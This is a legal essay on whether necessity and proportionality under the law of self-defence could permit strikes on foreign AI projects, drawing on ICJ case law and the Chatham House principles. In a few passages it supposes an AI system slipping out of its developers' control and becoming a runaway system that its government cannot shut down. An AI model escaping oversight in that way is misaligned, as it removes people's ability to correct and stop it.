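# Necessity and proportionality limits on self-defence strikes against AI projects

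## The law of self-defence and why it is applied to AI projects

In international law, self-defence is a state's right to use force in response to an armed attack. It is an exception to the general ban on force between states, and any force used must be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers developed these two conditions with armies, warships and armed bands in mind. Some writers on AI policy now argue that a state could invoke this right to justify striking another state's AI project. An AI project here means an organised effort to build a highly capable AI system, including its data centres, chips, software, trained models and staff. Iran has already attacked data centres in war, deliberately striking two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 (*AI Sovereignty*, 2026).

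### The ban on force and the ways around it

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force against any other state. *Article 51*, Nolte and Randelzhofer's (2012) chapter in a standard Oxford commentary on the Charter, points out that this ban covers any use or threat of force, not only war. Firing a single missile at a server hall in another state would therefore need a legal justification, and so would publicly threatening to fire it.

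One legal basis for using force is authorisation by the UN Security Council. Under Articles 39 to 42 of the UN Charter, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then turn to armed force if it considers that milder measures, such as cutting trade or communications, have failed or would fail. A "threat to the peace" can fall well short of an attack, so the Council could in principle act against an AI project long before any single state could claim self-defence. But a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Parties to a dispute have to abstain only when the Council is dealing with peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto the use of force against itself. In practice, the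 Council therefore cannot authorise force against an American or Chinese project.

The Charter's other exception to the ban on force is Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain international peace and security, and the defending state must immediately report its actions to the Council.

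A foreign strike on a facility does not breach Article 2(4) if the government of the territory has invited it. *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute post by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists consent alongside the two Charter exceptions. The post is drawn from their 2024 book chapter on sabotaging Chinese AI research. Consent could matter if a government lost control of a project and asked for help. But most writers worry about a project that its government wants and defends, and a state striking that project would have to rely on Article 51.

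### Armed attack

The right of self-defence under Article 51 depends on an "armed attack", which the Charter does not define. Nolte and Randelzhofer, who describe their position as the prevailing one, treat the term as narrower than "use of force". An armed attack must be relatively large in scale, sufficiently grave, and substantial in its effects. On their view, a border patrol that strays into a neighbour's territory may well break Article 2(4) without giving the neighbour a right to strike back across the border. *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst 2005), a statement of the law drawn up at the London institute Chatham House, instead counts any use of armed force, however small. This disagreement hardly matters for a threatened catastrophe, which would meet any threshold.

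Other parts of the definition of an armed attack matter more. Wilmshurst says an armed attack is intentional, involves armed force rather than economic damage, and comes from outside the territory that the defending state controls. If a country's AI companies bankrupted every competitor abroad, that would not be an armed attack, even though it would do terrible harm to the country's rivals.

Harm done through computers is harder to classify, and a powerful AI system might well cause harm that way. The Chatham House text treats a virus that disables the technology controlling a state's water as economic damage, which does not justify self-defence unless it is the prelude to a military attack. Nolte and Randelzhofer, writing seven years later, disagree, holding that disabling vital infrastructure can be an armed attack if it cripples the state or the basic living conditions of its people and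 nobody can repair it quickly enough. The later view seems better, because a population without water suffers much the same whether a bomb or a program shut off the pumps. Even so, the state claiming self-defence would have to show who was responsible, and Nolte and Randelzhofer think most such claims would fail on this point. They generally put the burden of proving an armed attack on the alleged victim.

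### Imminence

Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs", which leaves open whether a state must wait to be attacked before defending itself. Discussion usually starts with a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the border at night, boarded the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. An American was killed. Britain pleaded self-defence. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its men had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive". Webster wrote this in April 1841, as *The Law of the Day* records, though people often date it to 1837, the year of the raid.

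Lawyers take the requirement of imminence from Webster's words. A threatened attack must be about to happen, or waiting any longer must make defence impossible. Force used to avert such an attack before it begins is anticipatory self-defence, while force used against a threat that may arise later is preventive force. The strikes themselves can look identical, but they differ in the state of the other side's plans and preparations and in how much time remains to try alternatives to force.

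According to Nolte and Randelzhofer, states have never agreed that anticipatory self-defence is lawful, and older writers often rejected it outright because the wording of Article 51 is against it and because any government can claim to have seen an attack coming. Most authors now accept a very narrow version. Preventive force has far less support. In 2002 the United States claimed a broad right to act "preemptively" against terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and the invasion of Iraq followed a year later. Some states approved of the claim, but most rejected it. Wilmshurst concludes that preventive force has no basis in international law.

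AI projects are hard to place on either side of this line. The argument for striking early is that a sufficiently capable system might be impossible to resist once it exists, so the last chance to defend oneself comes while it is still being built. This relies on the second half of the imminence requirement, that waiting would be too late, but omits the first, that somebody is threatening an attack. Without such a threat, no attack is imminent and the argument is for preventive force, however little time remains to act.

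### Necessity, proportionality and the two bodies of law

Necessity means that no practical alternative to force is likely to end or avert the attack. Proportionality has two limbs. The first is that the defending state uses no more force than it needs to end or avert the attack. The second is that the damage it does is not excessive compared with the harm expected from the attack.

Both tests belong to the *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may use force at all. The *jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties may fight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists humanitarian law's main rules on attacks, which are to distinguish military objectives from civilians, respect proportionality and take feasible precautions beforehand. Proportionality has a different meaning in each body of law. In humanitarian law, a commander compares the civilian harm and military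 advantage expected from a single attack. In the law of self-defence, proportionality is judged over the whole operation, as Wilmshurst notes, and humanitarian law governs individual choices of target.

Suppose a state fears that its neighbour's lead in AI will let it dominate the region in ten years. The neighbour is planning no attack. The fearful state bombs a data centre that runs targeting software for the neighbour's army. It strikes at night with guided weapons, and no civilian dies. The building may well have been a lawful target. A data centre is ordinarily a civilian object, but ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that it can become a military objective if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action. The pilots may have broken no rule of humanitarian law, but their government has still started an unlawful war, because no armed attack had happened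 or was imminent. Conversely, a state fully entitled to defend itself can commit war crimes while doing so.

The laws governing the start and the conduct of war offer little guidance on the years before one. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises this traditional division for neglecting peacetime preparation, particularly the legal and political judgments that engineers build into military software long before anyone uses it. The same gap makes foreign AI projects hard to deal with under the law of self-defence. Building one is a peacetime activity, and the law on force has no rule for when building something dangerous becomes an attack.

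### What an AI project consists of

The visible part of an AI project is the data centre, a large building or group of buildings filled with specialised chips. Engineers train a model there by running large amounts of data through the chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months until it performs well. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of that file and suitable chips and software can run the model elsewhere.

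Data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. *From battlefields to data centres*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, compares many of them to small cities in size and describes them as dependent on fragile local power grids. Transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace, so an attacker could stop work without damaging any chips. The article adds that data centres mainly support civilian services such as banking and healthcare. They are also very expensive. *AI Sovereignty* puts the cost of one site in the Emirates that Iran threatened, part of the Stargate programme, at $30 billion.

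A project also needs people and fuel. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), the limits on AI development include natural gas in the United States and coal in China, up to $9 trillion of capital spending over five years, electricians and other builders, and elite engineers and data scientists who "can be numbered in the hundreds". Corn and Jensen's Lieber Institute post adds training data, which an adversary could corrupt without breaking anything.

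These parts differ as targets. Power lines and cooling plants are exposed, but an owner can rebuild them. The weights are a file, so destroying the building achieves little if a copy is stored in another city. The engineers carry the knowledge in their heads, and most of them are civilians, whom humanitarian law protects from deliberate attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. A state that claims it had to strike would need to explain which of these parts it had to hit and what that would achieve.

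### Two dangers

Most of the debate about striking AI projects concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. No one is known to have built one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a rival's attempt to build one would endanger other states, because the rival could use the system to overpower everyone else if it kept control, and the system itself would be the danger if it did not. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

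Using AI to attack another state and using it to gain dominance look very different under Article 51. A government that uses an AI system to launch weapons or wreck another country's power supply has made a familiar kind of attack by new means. The difficulty is showing beforehand that it intends to do so. On the closest earlier problem, weapons of mass destruction, Wilmshurst concludes that possessing them without hostile intent does not in itself give other states a right of self-defence, though the difficulty of reading intent and the consequences of misjudging it are both relevant when those states judge imminence. Dominance alone does not give them that right either, because a state could become overwhelmingly powerful and use that power to extract concessions without using or threatening armed force.

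Self-defence is harder to invoke against the risk that developers lose control of an AI, because they intend no harm and may be the first victims. If an armed attack must be intentional, as Wilmshurst holds, an accident does not qualify, however many people it kills. Lawyers do not all accept that intention is part of the definition, and a state contemplating a strike would rely on those who leave it out. The state could also find some support in Wilmshurst's view that an indiscriminate attack counts as an attack on each state it threatens, which suggests that a danger to the whole world is not ruled out merely because it targets no particular state.

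The law on self-defence against armed groups is another possible basis for using force against AI projects. Wilmshurst would allow force, as a last resort, against a group that threatens a large-scale attack from the territory of a state unable or unwilling to stop it. Nolte and Randelzhofer generally also require that the group's attack be attributable to a state, but they relax this for large-scale attacks from a state that is manifestly incapable of preventing them. A runaway AI system that its own government could not shut down would resemble such a group in some respects. But these rules developed in response to guerrillas and terrorists, who have their own purposes and choose their victims, and it is very uncertain whether they extend to software.

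### Whether building AI can be an armed attack

Necessity and proportionality limit a right of self-defence that exists only if there is an actual or imminent armed attack. Without that right, a strike is unlawful even if it is small, precise and the only option that would have worked.

It is disputed whether AI development can ever amount to an armed attack. Corn and Jensen think it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI would meet the threshold of an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about AI research in general, so their conclusion carries less weight for a project on the verge of superintelligence, though their reasoning that research is not force would largely still apply.

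Support for applying self-defence to AI projects comes more from proposals than from precedents. Under *Article XII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the parties would recognise superintelligence development anywhere as a threat to them all and accept that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another draft, keeps narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja go further in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". That is a claim about strategy. The test in the UN Charter is an armed attack, not an "act of war", and a bid for dominance meets that test only when force is used or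 is about to be.

Under current law, Corn and Jensen have the stronger argument, at least for any project whose owners have not threatened anyone. The following sections nevertheless assume, for the sake of argument, that some AI project has become an imminent armed attack, because the two limits apply only in that case.

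## What the International Court of Justice has required

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, decides disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction and gives legal advice to UN bodies. Four of its decisions deal with necessity and proportionality. One was advice on nuclear weapons. The other three settled disputes about American operations against Nicaragua, American attacks on Iranian oil platforms and Uganda's invasion of the Congo, and the judges rejected the claim of self-defence in each.

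A judgment binds only the states in the case. These decisions matter to other states because the judges treated necessity and proportionality as customary international law, the unwritten rules that come from what states generally do and accept as law. A government that bombed an AI facility in self-defence would still have to meet both tests, even though the UN Charter mentions neither.

### Nicaragua v. United States (1986)

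In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. It also attacked Nicaragua more directly. In early 1984 people paid by an American government agency laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports, and the United States gave international shipping no official warning. American agents also planned and supported speedboat and helicopter raids on ports and oil installations. A raid on the port of Corinto in October 1983 destroyed five storage tanks and millions of gallons of fuel, and forced large numbers of residents to leave.

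The United States said it was acting in collective self-defence, which means using force to help another state that has suffered an armed attack. It mainly claimed to be helping El Salvador, whose rebels were receiving weapons from Nicaragua. The ICJ rejected this argument because it found no armed attack. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if they do what an army would do, but giving weapons or supplies to another country's rebels is not. El Salvador had also not behaved like a state under attack. It did not publicly say that it had been attacked, or that it had asked for American help, until August 1984, years after the American operations began.

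That was enough to decide the matter, but the court also considered necessity and proportionality, which both governments agreed applied. It described them as a well-established customary rule that self-defence justifies only measures "proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it".

American action against Nicaragua failed the necessity test because it came too late. El Salvador's government had completely repulsed the rebels' major offensive by January 1981, and the United States began its measures in December of that year, or in March at the earliest. By then El Salvador had removed the main danger without them.

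The Court did not decide whether US support for the contras was proportionate. It found that mining Nicaragua's ports and raiding its ports and oil installations could not have been proportionate to Nicaragua's aid to the Salvadoran rebels, whatever the exact scale of that aid. The Court also objected that the United States had continued its actions long after anyone could reasonably have thought that an armed attack was under way.

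The same reasoning would require a state that bombed an AI facility to show that the danger still existed when it struck. If the other government had already shut the system down, or the victim had already contained the attack, bombing the facility months later would be punishment for a danger that had passed.

Under the judgment, a state that claimed to be protecting others from an AI project would also need a victim state to declare that it had been attacked and to ask for help. If the project had caused harm short of an armed attack, outside states could not respond with force. The ICJ held that only the victims of Nicaragua's interference could have taken proportionate counter-measures against it, and the United States was not one of them.

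### The nuclear weapons opinion (1996)

The UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered with an advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The judges had no defendant and no actual use of force to assess, so they could discuss the necessity and proportionality tests only in general terms.

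The Court held that necessity and proportionality apply to self-defence "whatever the means of force employed", and observed that the Charter's rules on force neither permit nor prohibit any particular weapon. A government therefore could not avoid these limits by using malicious software instead of missiles to disable a data centre, provided that the sabotage amounted to a use of force.

Some states argued that using nuclear weapons could never be proportionate, because any use would carry an extremely strong risk of escalation and devastation. The ICJ did not accept that proportionality by itself rules out nuclear weapons in every case. It declined to quantify the risk or to ask whether small battlefield weapons might be precise enough to limit it. It said that states judging proportionality must bear in mind the nature of these weapons and the "profound risks" that go with them. The risk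 of escalation is therefore relevant, but the court gave no guidance on how much weight to give it.

The ICJ also said that states must consider environmental damage when they assess what is necessary and proportionate "in the pursuit of legitimate military objectives". That phrase sounds more like humanitarian law than the law of self-defence, and the opinion does not clearly separate the two here.

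In the best-known passage of its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said it could not reach a definitive conclusion on whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatens its survival. In the same part of its answer, it found that their use would generally break the law of armed conflict. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the President of the Court decided it with his casting vote.

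The Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons offers little support for an exception based on the belief that superintelligence threatens everyone's survival. The judges left open whether using nuclear weapons could be lawful when a state's survival is at stake, but not whether that state must satisfy the law of self-defence. They described the right to defend one's survival as a right to act "in accordance with Article 51", and held unanimously that nuclear force is unlawful if it fails to meet all the requirements of that article. A state fighting for its existence therefore still needs an armed attack to justify self-defence, and its response must still be necessary and proportionate.

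In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ was unwilling to say that even the most destructive weapons are always excessive when a state's survival is at stake. A government facing a real attack by an extremely powerful AI system could use this to argue that a large conventional strike was not excessive. But the court's refusal to rule out such weapons did not amount to approval, and the opinion dealt with no actual war. The ICJ also said that giving the opinion would not require it to write "scenarios" or evaluate disputed strategic and scientific information. A judge in a case about an AI strike would almost certainly have to do both.

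Under the opinion, the proportionality assessment for bombing an AI facility would include the risk of a wider war. If the facility belonged to a nuclear-armed country, the few deaths in the building would be a small part of the harm the attacker had risked.

The ICJ also reasoned in the opinion that if using force in a given case would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. One of its examples was threatening force to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". The rule applies to Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of mutual assured AI malfunction whenever the threatened sabotage would amount to force. A government could lawfully warn that it will bomb any data centre used to train a superintelligence only if the bombing would be lawful self-defence.

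### Oil Platforms (2003)

The ICJ dispute most like a strike on an AI facility is *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003). The American navy had destroyed offshore oil installations. *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003* (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018) notes that the National Iranian Oil Company owned them and ran them for commercial purposes. The United States said Iran was also using them for military operations. Many large data centres could face the same allegation.

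The attacks took place during the Iran-Iraq War, when both sides were laying mines in the Gulf. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later American warships destroyed platforms in the Reshadat complex after warning the people on board to leave. The United States said that Iranians had used the platforms to track convoys by radar, coordinate minelaying and fire at American helicopters.

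On 14 April 1988 an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine, which injured ten sailors and badly damaged the ship but did not sink it. Four days later the United States attacked Iran's Salman and Nasr oil complexes as part of a larger operation, Praying Mantis, in which it also destroyed two Iranian frigates and other naval vessels and aircraft. According to Iran, both complexes were out of action for about four years.

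#### No measure of discretion

Iran sued under a 1955 treaty with the United States that protected freedom of commerce between them. The treaty made an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The United States argued that it had honestly considered the attacks necessary and that a state acting in good faith should have some discretion. Iran accepted that protecting American ships and crews was a reasonable interest, but denied that destroying the platforms was necessary for that purpose.

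The ICJ turned to the law of self-defence without deciding how much discretion the treaty allowed. It called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'". A court can therefore examine the question for itself and find that force was unnecessary, even if the government sincerely believed otherwise.

#### What the United States could not prove

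The United States first had to prove that it had suffered an armed attack by Iran. It could not produce fragments of the missile that hit the tanker, and the judges found its satellite pictures of the alleged launch sites too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer testified that he had seen the missile's path, but he did so ten years later, and the Arabic version of his statement left out the missile's direction. Press and shipping reports that blamed Iran were of little use because their original sources were unknown.

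The evidence about the mine was stronger. American and allied forces had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The ICJ called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to trigger the right of self-defence, but it was not satisfied that Iran had laid this mine.

If that evidence was not enough, satellite pictures of a data centre and a forecast of what its owners might do with it seem unlikely to be. A state also has limited freedom to collect better evidence on site. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that unauthorised American reconnaissance flights had violated Nicaragua's sovereignty, although Washington said they were checking reports of Nicaraguan intervention. The court also recalled its 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case, which refused to recognise a right to intervene in another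 state's territory to gather evidence.

#### Necessity and the missing complaint

The judges then assumed, for the sake of discussion, that Iranians had used the platforms as the United States claimed. They still were not satisfied that attacking the platforms was necessary to respond to the missile or the mine. Lawyers distinguish between general necessity, which is whether a state needs to use force at all, and specific necessity, which is whether it needs to strike a particular target. The Court's objections concerned specific necessity.

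One of the ICJ's objections was that there was no evidence that the United States had ever complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, although it had complained repeatedly about mines and attacks on neutral ships. To the court, this did not suggest that the Americans had seen attacking the platforms as necessary. In the October 1987 attack, American forces also hit a platform called R-4, which they had not previously identified as an appropriate military target. They chose it that day as a "target of opportunity", which makes it difficult to argue that hitting it was indispensable.

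The ICJ treated the missing complaint as evidence of what the United States had thought at the time. It did not say that a state must always complain before it strikes. In the Nicaragua case, it had made similar use of the American failure to report to the Security Council. Because the necessity test is objective, a government's honest belief that a strike was necessary is not enough to meet it, though what the government did before the strike can undermine its claim.

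A state may have good reasons not to complain before it strikes. A complaint about a particular data centre could prompt its owners to copy the model weights to another site, and the state would lose its chance to destroy them. The Court did not consider this problem, because oil platforms cannot be moved quickly. A state that relied on the need for surprise would be making an argument that the Court has not yet addressed.

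#### Proportionality and the whole operation

The ICJ reached different conclusions about the proportionality of the two American attacks. It said that the October 1987 attack might have been proportionate if the missile strike on the tanker had been an armed attack by Iran and the response had been necessary. It gave no reasons, but the attack hit only oil installations, and the navy had told the people on them to leave.

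The ICJ found that neither Operation Praying Mantis as a whole, in April 1988, nor its attack on two oil complexes alone was proportionate. The operation was a response to an unidentified party's mining of one warship, which had not sunk and on which nobody had died. The judges refused to consider only the destruction of the complexes, saying that they could not ignore the full scale of the operation.

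By fourteen votes to two, the judges found that self-defence did not justify the American attacks. Iran nevertheless lost its claim for breach of the treaty because, as *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* explains, the attacks had not adversely affected commerce between the two countries.

A state that had bombed an AI facility would have to explain whether it had ever raised the activity there with the other government, and how the facility was connected to the attack it feared. A court would also consider everything else the state hit in the same operation, such as radar stations, airfields and power plants.

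A strike on an AI facility could be easier to justify in one respect than the American strikes on Iran's oil platforms. Even on the American account, the platforms only helped Iran to carry out attacks, whereas destroying a data centre might stop an attack by a dangerous AI system running inside it. But the state would have to prove that the system was there, and the presence of a military customer would probably not be enough. The ICJ was not persuaded that a limited military presence had turned the oil platforms into military installations.

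### Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda (2005)

In the late 1990s the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), a Ugandan rebel group, were attacking Uganda from bases in eastern Congo. In June 1998 attackers killed 33 students at a technical school and abducted another 106. The Ugandan and Congolese governments had been working together against rebels near the border, but relations broke down that summer as civil war began in the Congo. Uganda launched an offensive called Operation Safe Haven. By 1 September its troops had reached the city of Kisangani, far from the border, and one brigade fought its way to Isiro, about 580 kilometres inside the country.

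In the case that followed, the ICJ (2005) first examined Uganda's stated aims. A document from Uganda's high command cited the need to secure "legitimate security interests" and listed five aims, including keeping Sudan from using Congolese territory to destabilise Uganda and preventing a political vacuum from harming Ugandan interests. Only one of the five, neutralising Ugandan rebels who were receiving outside help, concerned anything that had already happened. The court called the needs described in the document "essentially preventative".

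Uganda also had to show that the Congolese government was responsible for the rebel attacks. Much of its evidence was its own political statements and military intelligence papers, many unsigned or undated. The ICJ found no satisfactory proof. One independent report suggested instead that the Congolese army was unable, rather than unwilling, to control the border area. Because Uganda could not attribute an armed attack to the Congo, it had no right of self-defence against the Congo.

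The judges said they therefore did not need to apply necessity or proportionality. They still observed, in one sentence, that Uganda's capture of airports and other places "many hundreds of kilometres" from its border seemed neither necessary nor proportionate as a response to the cross-border attacks. The remark concerns where Uganda's forces went as much as the scale of the operation. The attacks came from rebels near the border, and troops at a distant airport were doing little to prevent them.

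The next paragraph of the judgment is more general and more important for AI. The ICJ wrote that Article 51 does not let a state use force "to protect perceived security interests" outside the article's strict limits. It added that a worried state has other means available, "in particular, recourse to the Security Council".

For AI facilities, this would mean that a state that fears a rival's growing technological power could go to the Security Council but could not bomb the rival's laboratories on that ground. A state with a valid claim of self-defence would still have to confine its strikes to whatever was producing the attack, so one dangerous project would not justify destroying chip factories across the country.

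The judges did not consider what a state should do when the Security Council cannot act. Uganda's complaint was against a country with no veto, whereas a complaint about an American or Chinese project would be against a country that has one.

The judges also declined to say whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces that no government controls. The law on such attacks might apply if developers lost control of an AI system. The Court's ruling neither supports nor rules out a self-defence claim on that basis.

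According to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a further judgment in February 2022 ordered Uganda to pay the Congo $325 million for the invasion in five annual instalments, the last due in September 2026. A state that unlawfully attacked an AI project could also owe a large sum, because large data centres are expensive to build.

### No ruling on force before an attack

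The Court did not decide in any of these cases whether a state may use force to prevent an attack that has not yet begun. Nicaragua and the United States argued only about attacks that had allegedly already happened, so the Court expressly gave no view on an imminent one. Uganda likewise insisted that it was not acting against an anticipated attack, and the Court again did not decide the question. In the oil platforms case, the United States relied on a missile and a mine that had already exploded. In the nuclear weapons opinion, the Court referred to extreme circumstances of self-defence but did not say whether the other side must have struck first.

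The Court came closest to an answer in its comment on Uganda's "preventative" aims. It did not help Uganda's case that most of its stated goals concerned the future. But the comment was about a vague wish for security, so we cannot infer from it how the judges would have treated convincing evidence that a particular attack was about to begin.

This gap affects necessity and proportionality as well as imminence. In the three disputes, the judges could compare the force used with something that had already happened, such as a damaged ship or a series of raids. A state that destroyed an AI project before the project caused any harm could offer only an estimate of the harm it would have caused. The Court has never had to decide how likely the predicted harm must be, or whether a small chance of catastrophe can justify more force than the near-certainty of a much smaller harm.

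The Court has usually compared the response with the armed attack, while some experts compare it with what the defending state needs to do to stop the attack. The Court's approach may not suit a strike made before any attack has happened, because there is no damage to measure the response against unless the harm that the defending state expects also counts.

### Criticism of the Court

Critics complain that the Court has said very little about how to apply its tests of necessity and proportionality. The 1986 judgment deals with both in one paragraph, the 2003 judgment mostly in two, and the 2005 judgment in a single sentence. The article *The Oil Platforms Case* concludes that the Court handled the law of self-defence inadequately in 2003 and should not have dealt with the case, at least not in the way it did.

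Some of the judges also had objections. *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* argues that her colleagues read an American statement out of context to justify discussing the security exception before asking whether the attacks had interfered with commerce. The order mattered because Iran's commerce claim failed anyway, so the judges could have dismissed it without discussing self-defence. A government that dislikes the passage on discretion therefore has a reason to call it unnecessary to the result.

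The Court had little need to develop a detailed method for judging necessity and proportionality, because in each dispute the state claiming self-defence had failed to prove an armed attack, and that was enough to defeat the claim. Its passages on the two limits are therefore short. They are clearest about responses that fell far outside the limits, like Uganda's, and give little help to a government deciding what it may do in a close case.

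The other main criticism is that the Court leaves states no margin of judgment. Governments decide quickly and with incomplete information whether to use force, while judges may examine the decision many years later. The oil platforms judgment came sixteen years after the first American attack. On this view, a court should ask only whether the government's decision was reasonable. Kooijmans, who agreed with the substance of the judgment, lists a "test of reasonableness" alongside a "legality test" in his analysis of the treaty's security exception.

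The main reply is that every government would otherwise judge its own case. Almost any attacker can call its decision reasonable, so the ban on force would restrain very few. The ICJ warned in *Corfu Channel* that a right of intervention would "be reserved for the most powerful States". The same concern applies to AI, since the countries best able to destroy a foreign project are likely to have projects of their own to protect.

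Pressure to loosen the rules grew after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Von Carlowitz, who had been counsel for Iran in the Oil Platforms case, quotes a UN panel on threats to security that did "not favour the rewriting or reinterpretation of Article 51". Iran had an obvious interest in strict rules, but the panel reached its own conclusion.

The two sides may be closer than they seem, because a strict test need not rely on hindsight. The judges said that a government's own opinion cannot decide whether force was necessary, but they did not say whether a court should judge by the facts as they later turned out or by what a careful government could have known at the time. The second standard would still leave the decision to the court, without condemning a state merely because the evidence later proved misleading.

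Whether a strike is judged by the true facts or by the evidence available at the time matters a great deal for AI projects. Suppose a government had strong evidence that a foreign system was about to attack its power grid, destroyed the data centre, and later learned that the system could not have done it. The strike would be unlawful under the first test but might be lawful under the second. Even the second test would require evidence that the government could show to a court, and in the Ugandan case unsigned intelligence reports were not enough.

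## What the Chatham House principles and other expert statements say

The ICJ did not say whether to judge a defending state by the facts as they turned out or by what it could have known when it acted. The Chatham House principles, written by a group of British specialists in 2005, take the second approach. Wilmshurst writes in a footnote that a state can assess necessity "only on the basis of the facts available at the time", though it must do so in good faith.

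Experts have written several lists of rules on self-defence. None binds a state, and the ICJ's Statute treats the writings of scholars as only a secondary aid to finding the law. The lists are useful because they explain more fully matters that the judges settled in a sentence or a paragraph, above all what a threatened state must try before it uses force and what its response must be proportionate to.

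### Who wrote them

Wilmshurst had resigned from the British Foreign Office in 2003 because she thought the invasion of Iraq unlawful. Two years later her programme at Chatham House sent a questionnaire on self-defence to a small group of academics and practitioners in Britain. Nine lawyers and three scholars of international relations answered. The participants met to discuss a paper based on the answers, and the programme then wrote seven principles with a commentary. Wilmshurst warns that the principles may not represent every participant's views.

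The principles therefore have limited authority, and no state adopted them. The group's members were also all based in Britain. One of them, Michael Wood, was then the Foreign Office's Legal Adviser, though he answered in a personal capacity. Another, Franklin Berman, had previously held that post. The principles are close to the British government's position, which the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, had explained to Parliament in April 2004. He accepted force against an imminent attack but rejected it against "a threat that is more remote".

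Still, the participants had different political outlooks. Christopher Greenwood had publicly defended the legality of the Iraq war, and Philippe Sands was one of its best-known critics. Sands nevertheless fully endorsed Greenwood's account of when a state may strike first.

Other statements have followed the Chatham House principles. The Institut de Droit International's *Present Problems of the Use of Armed Force in International Law* (2007) is a resolution of ten short paragraphs, adopted by a long-established association of international lawyers. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, who had answered the Chatham House questionnaire and later became the Foreign Office's Legal Adviser, published sixteen principles on attacks by armed groups. According to Wilmshurst and Wood's *Self-Defense Against Nonstate Actors* (2017), he issued them on his own responsibility and wanted to stimulate a wider debate.

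A large committee of the International Law Association spent more than seven years on the *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018). Its members did not all accept every phrase, but they believed the report reflected a common general position. Graham (2024), in *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*, describes a further project, which the scholars Yoram Dinstein and John Norton Moore began in 2018. Its drafters consulted government representatives in May 2023 and then added more evidence of states' legal positions. The representatives did not endorse the result.

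These texts are less independent of one another than they look. Wood chaired the International Law Association's committee, and Wilmshurst drafted part of its report. Two other members, Eric Myjer and Tom Ruys, also worked on the Virginia-Georgetown manual. The manual's experts all came from Europe, North America or Israel. The Association's committee also had members from Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, but its published list includes nobody from China, India or any African country. If its data centres were bombed, the Chinese government would have reason to question whether these texts reflect an international consensus.

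### Intention, capability and armed force

Under Principle 2 of Wilmshurst's text, a state may defend itself only against the threat or use of force by an attacker who has both the intention and the capability to attack. If the attack has not started, the defending state must itself face an actual threat of one. Economic harm alone does not justify self-defence, even if a computer virus paralyses a stock exchange.

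The capability requirement would make it hard for a state to justify an early strike on an AI project, because a developer halfway through training a model does not yet have the system that is supposed to carry out the attack. But in assessing imminence, Wilmshurst lets a state consider whether its opponent has a weapon of mass destruction or only some of the components. A partly trained model looks more like a component, so it would count towards imminence, though less than a finished system whose owner had threatened to use it.

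The people who answered the questionnaire disagreed about when an attack begins. Colin Warbrick wanted to drop imminence and ask only whether an attack had started, which he regarded as mainly a military judgement. A missile attack starts at launch, for example, and a naval attack starts when the fleet sails. Malcolm Shaw looked for the moment when, on the best evidence available, the other state had clearly committed itself, and thought that some computer network operations could mark that moment. Under either test, training a model would not be the start of an attack, but ordering a finished system to break into another country's missile controls might well be.

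James Gow, an international relations scholar, worried that technology with both civilian and military uses could make almost anything an armed attack. He suggested that it might be easier to work out what does not count as one. AI clearly raises this problem, since the same chips can run a hospital's software or a weapons programme.

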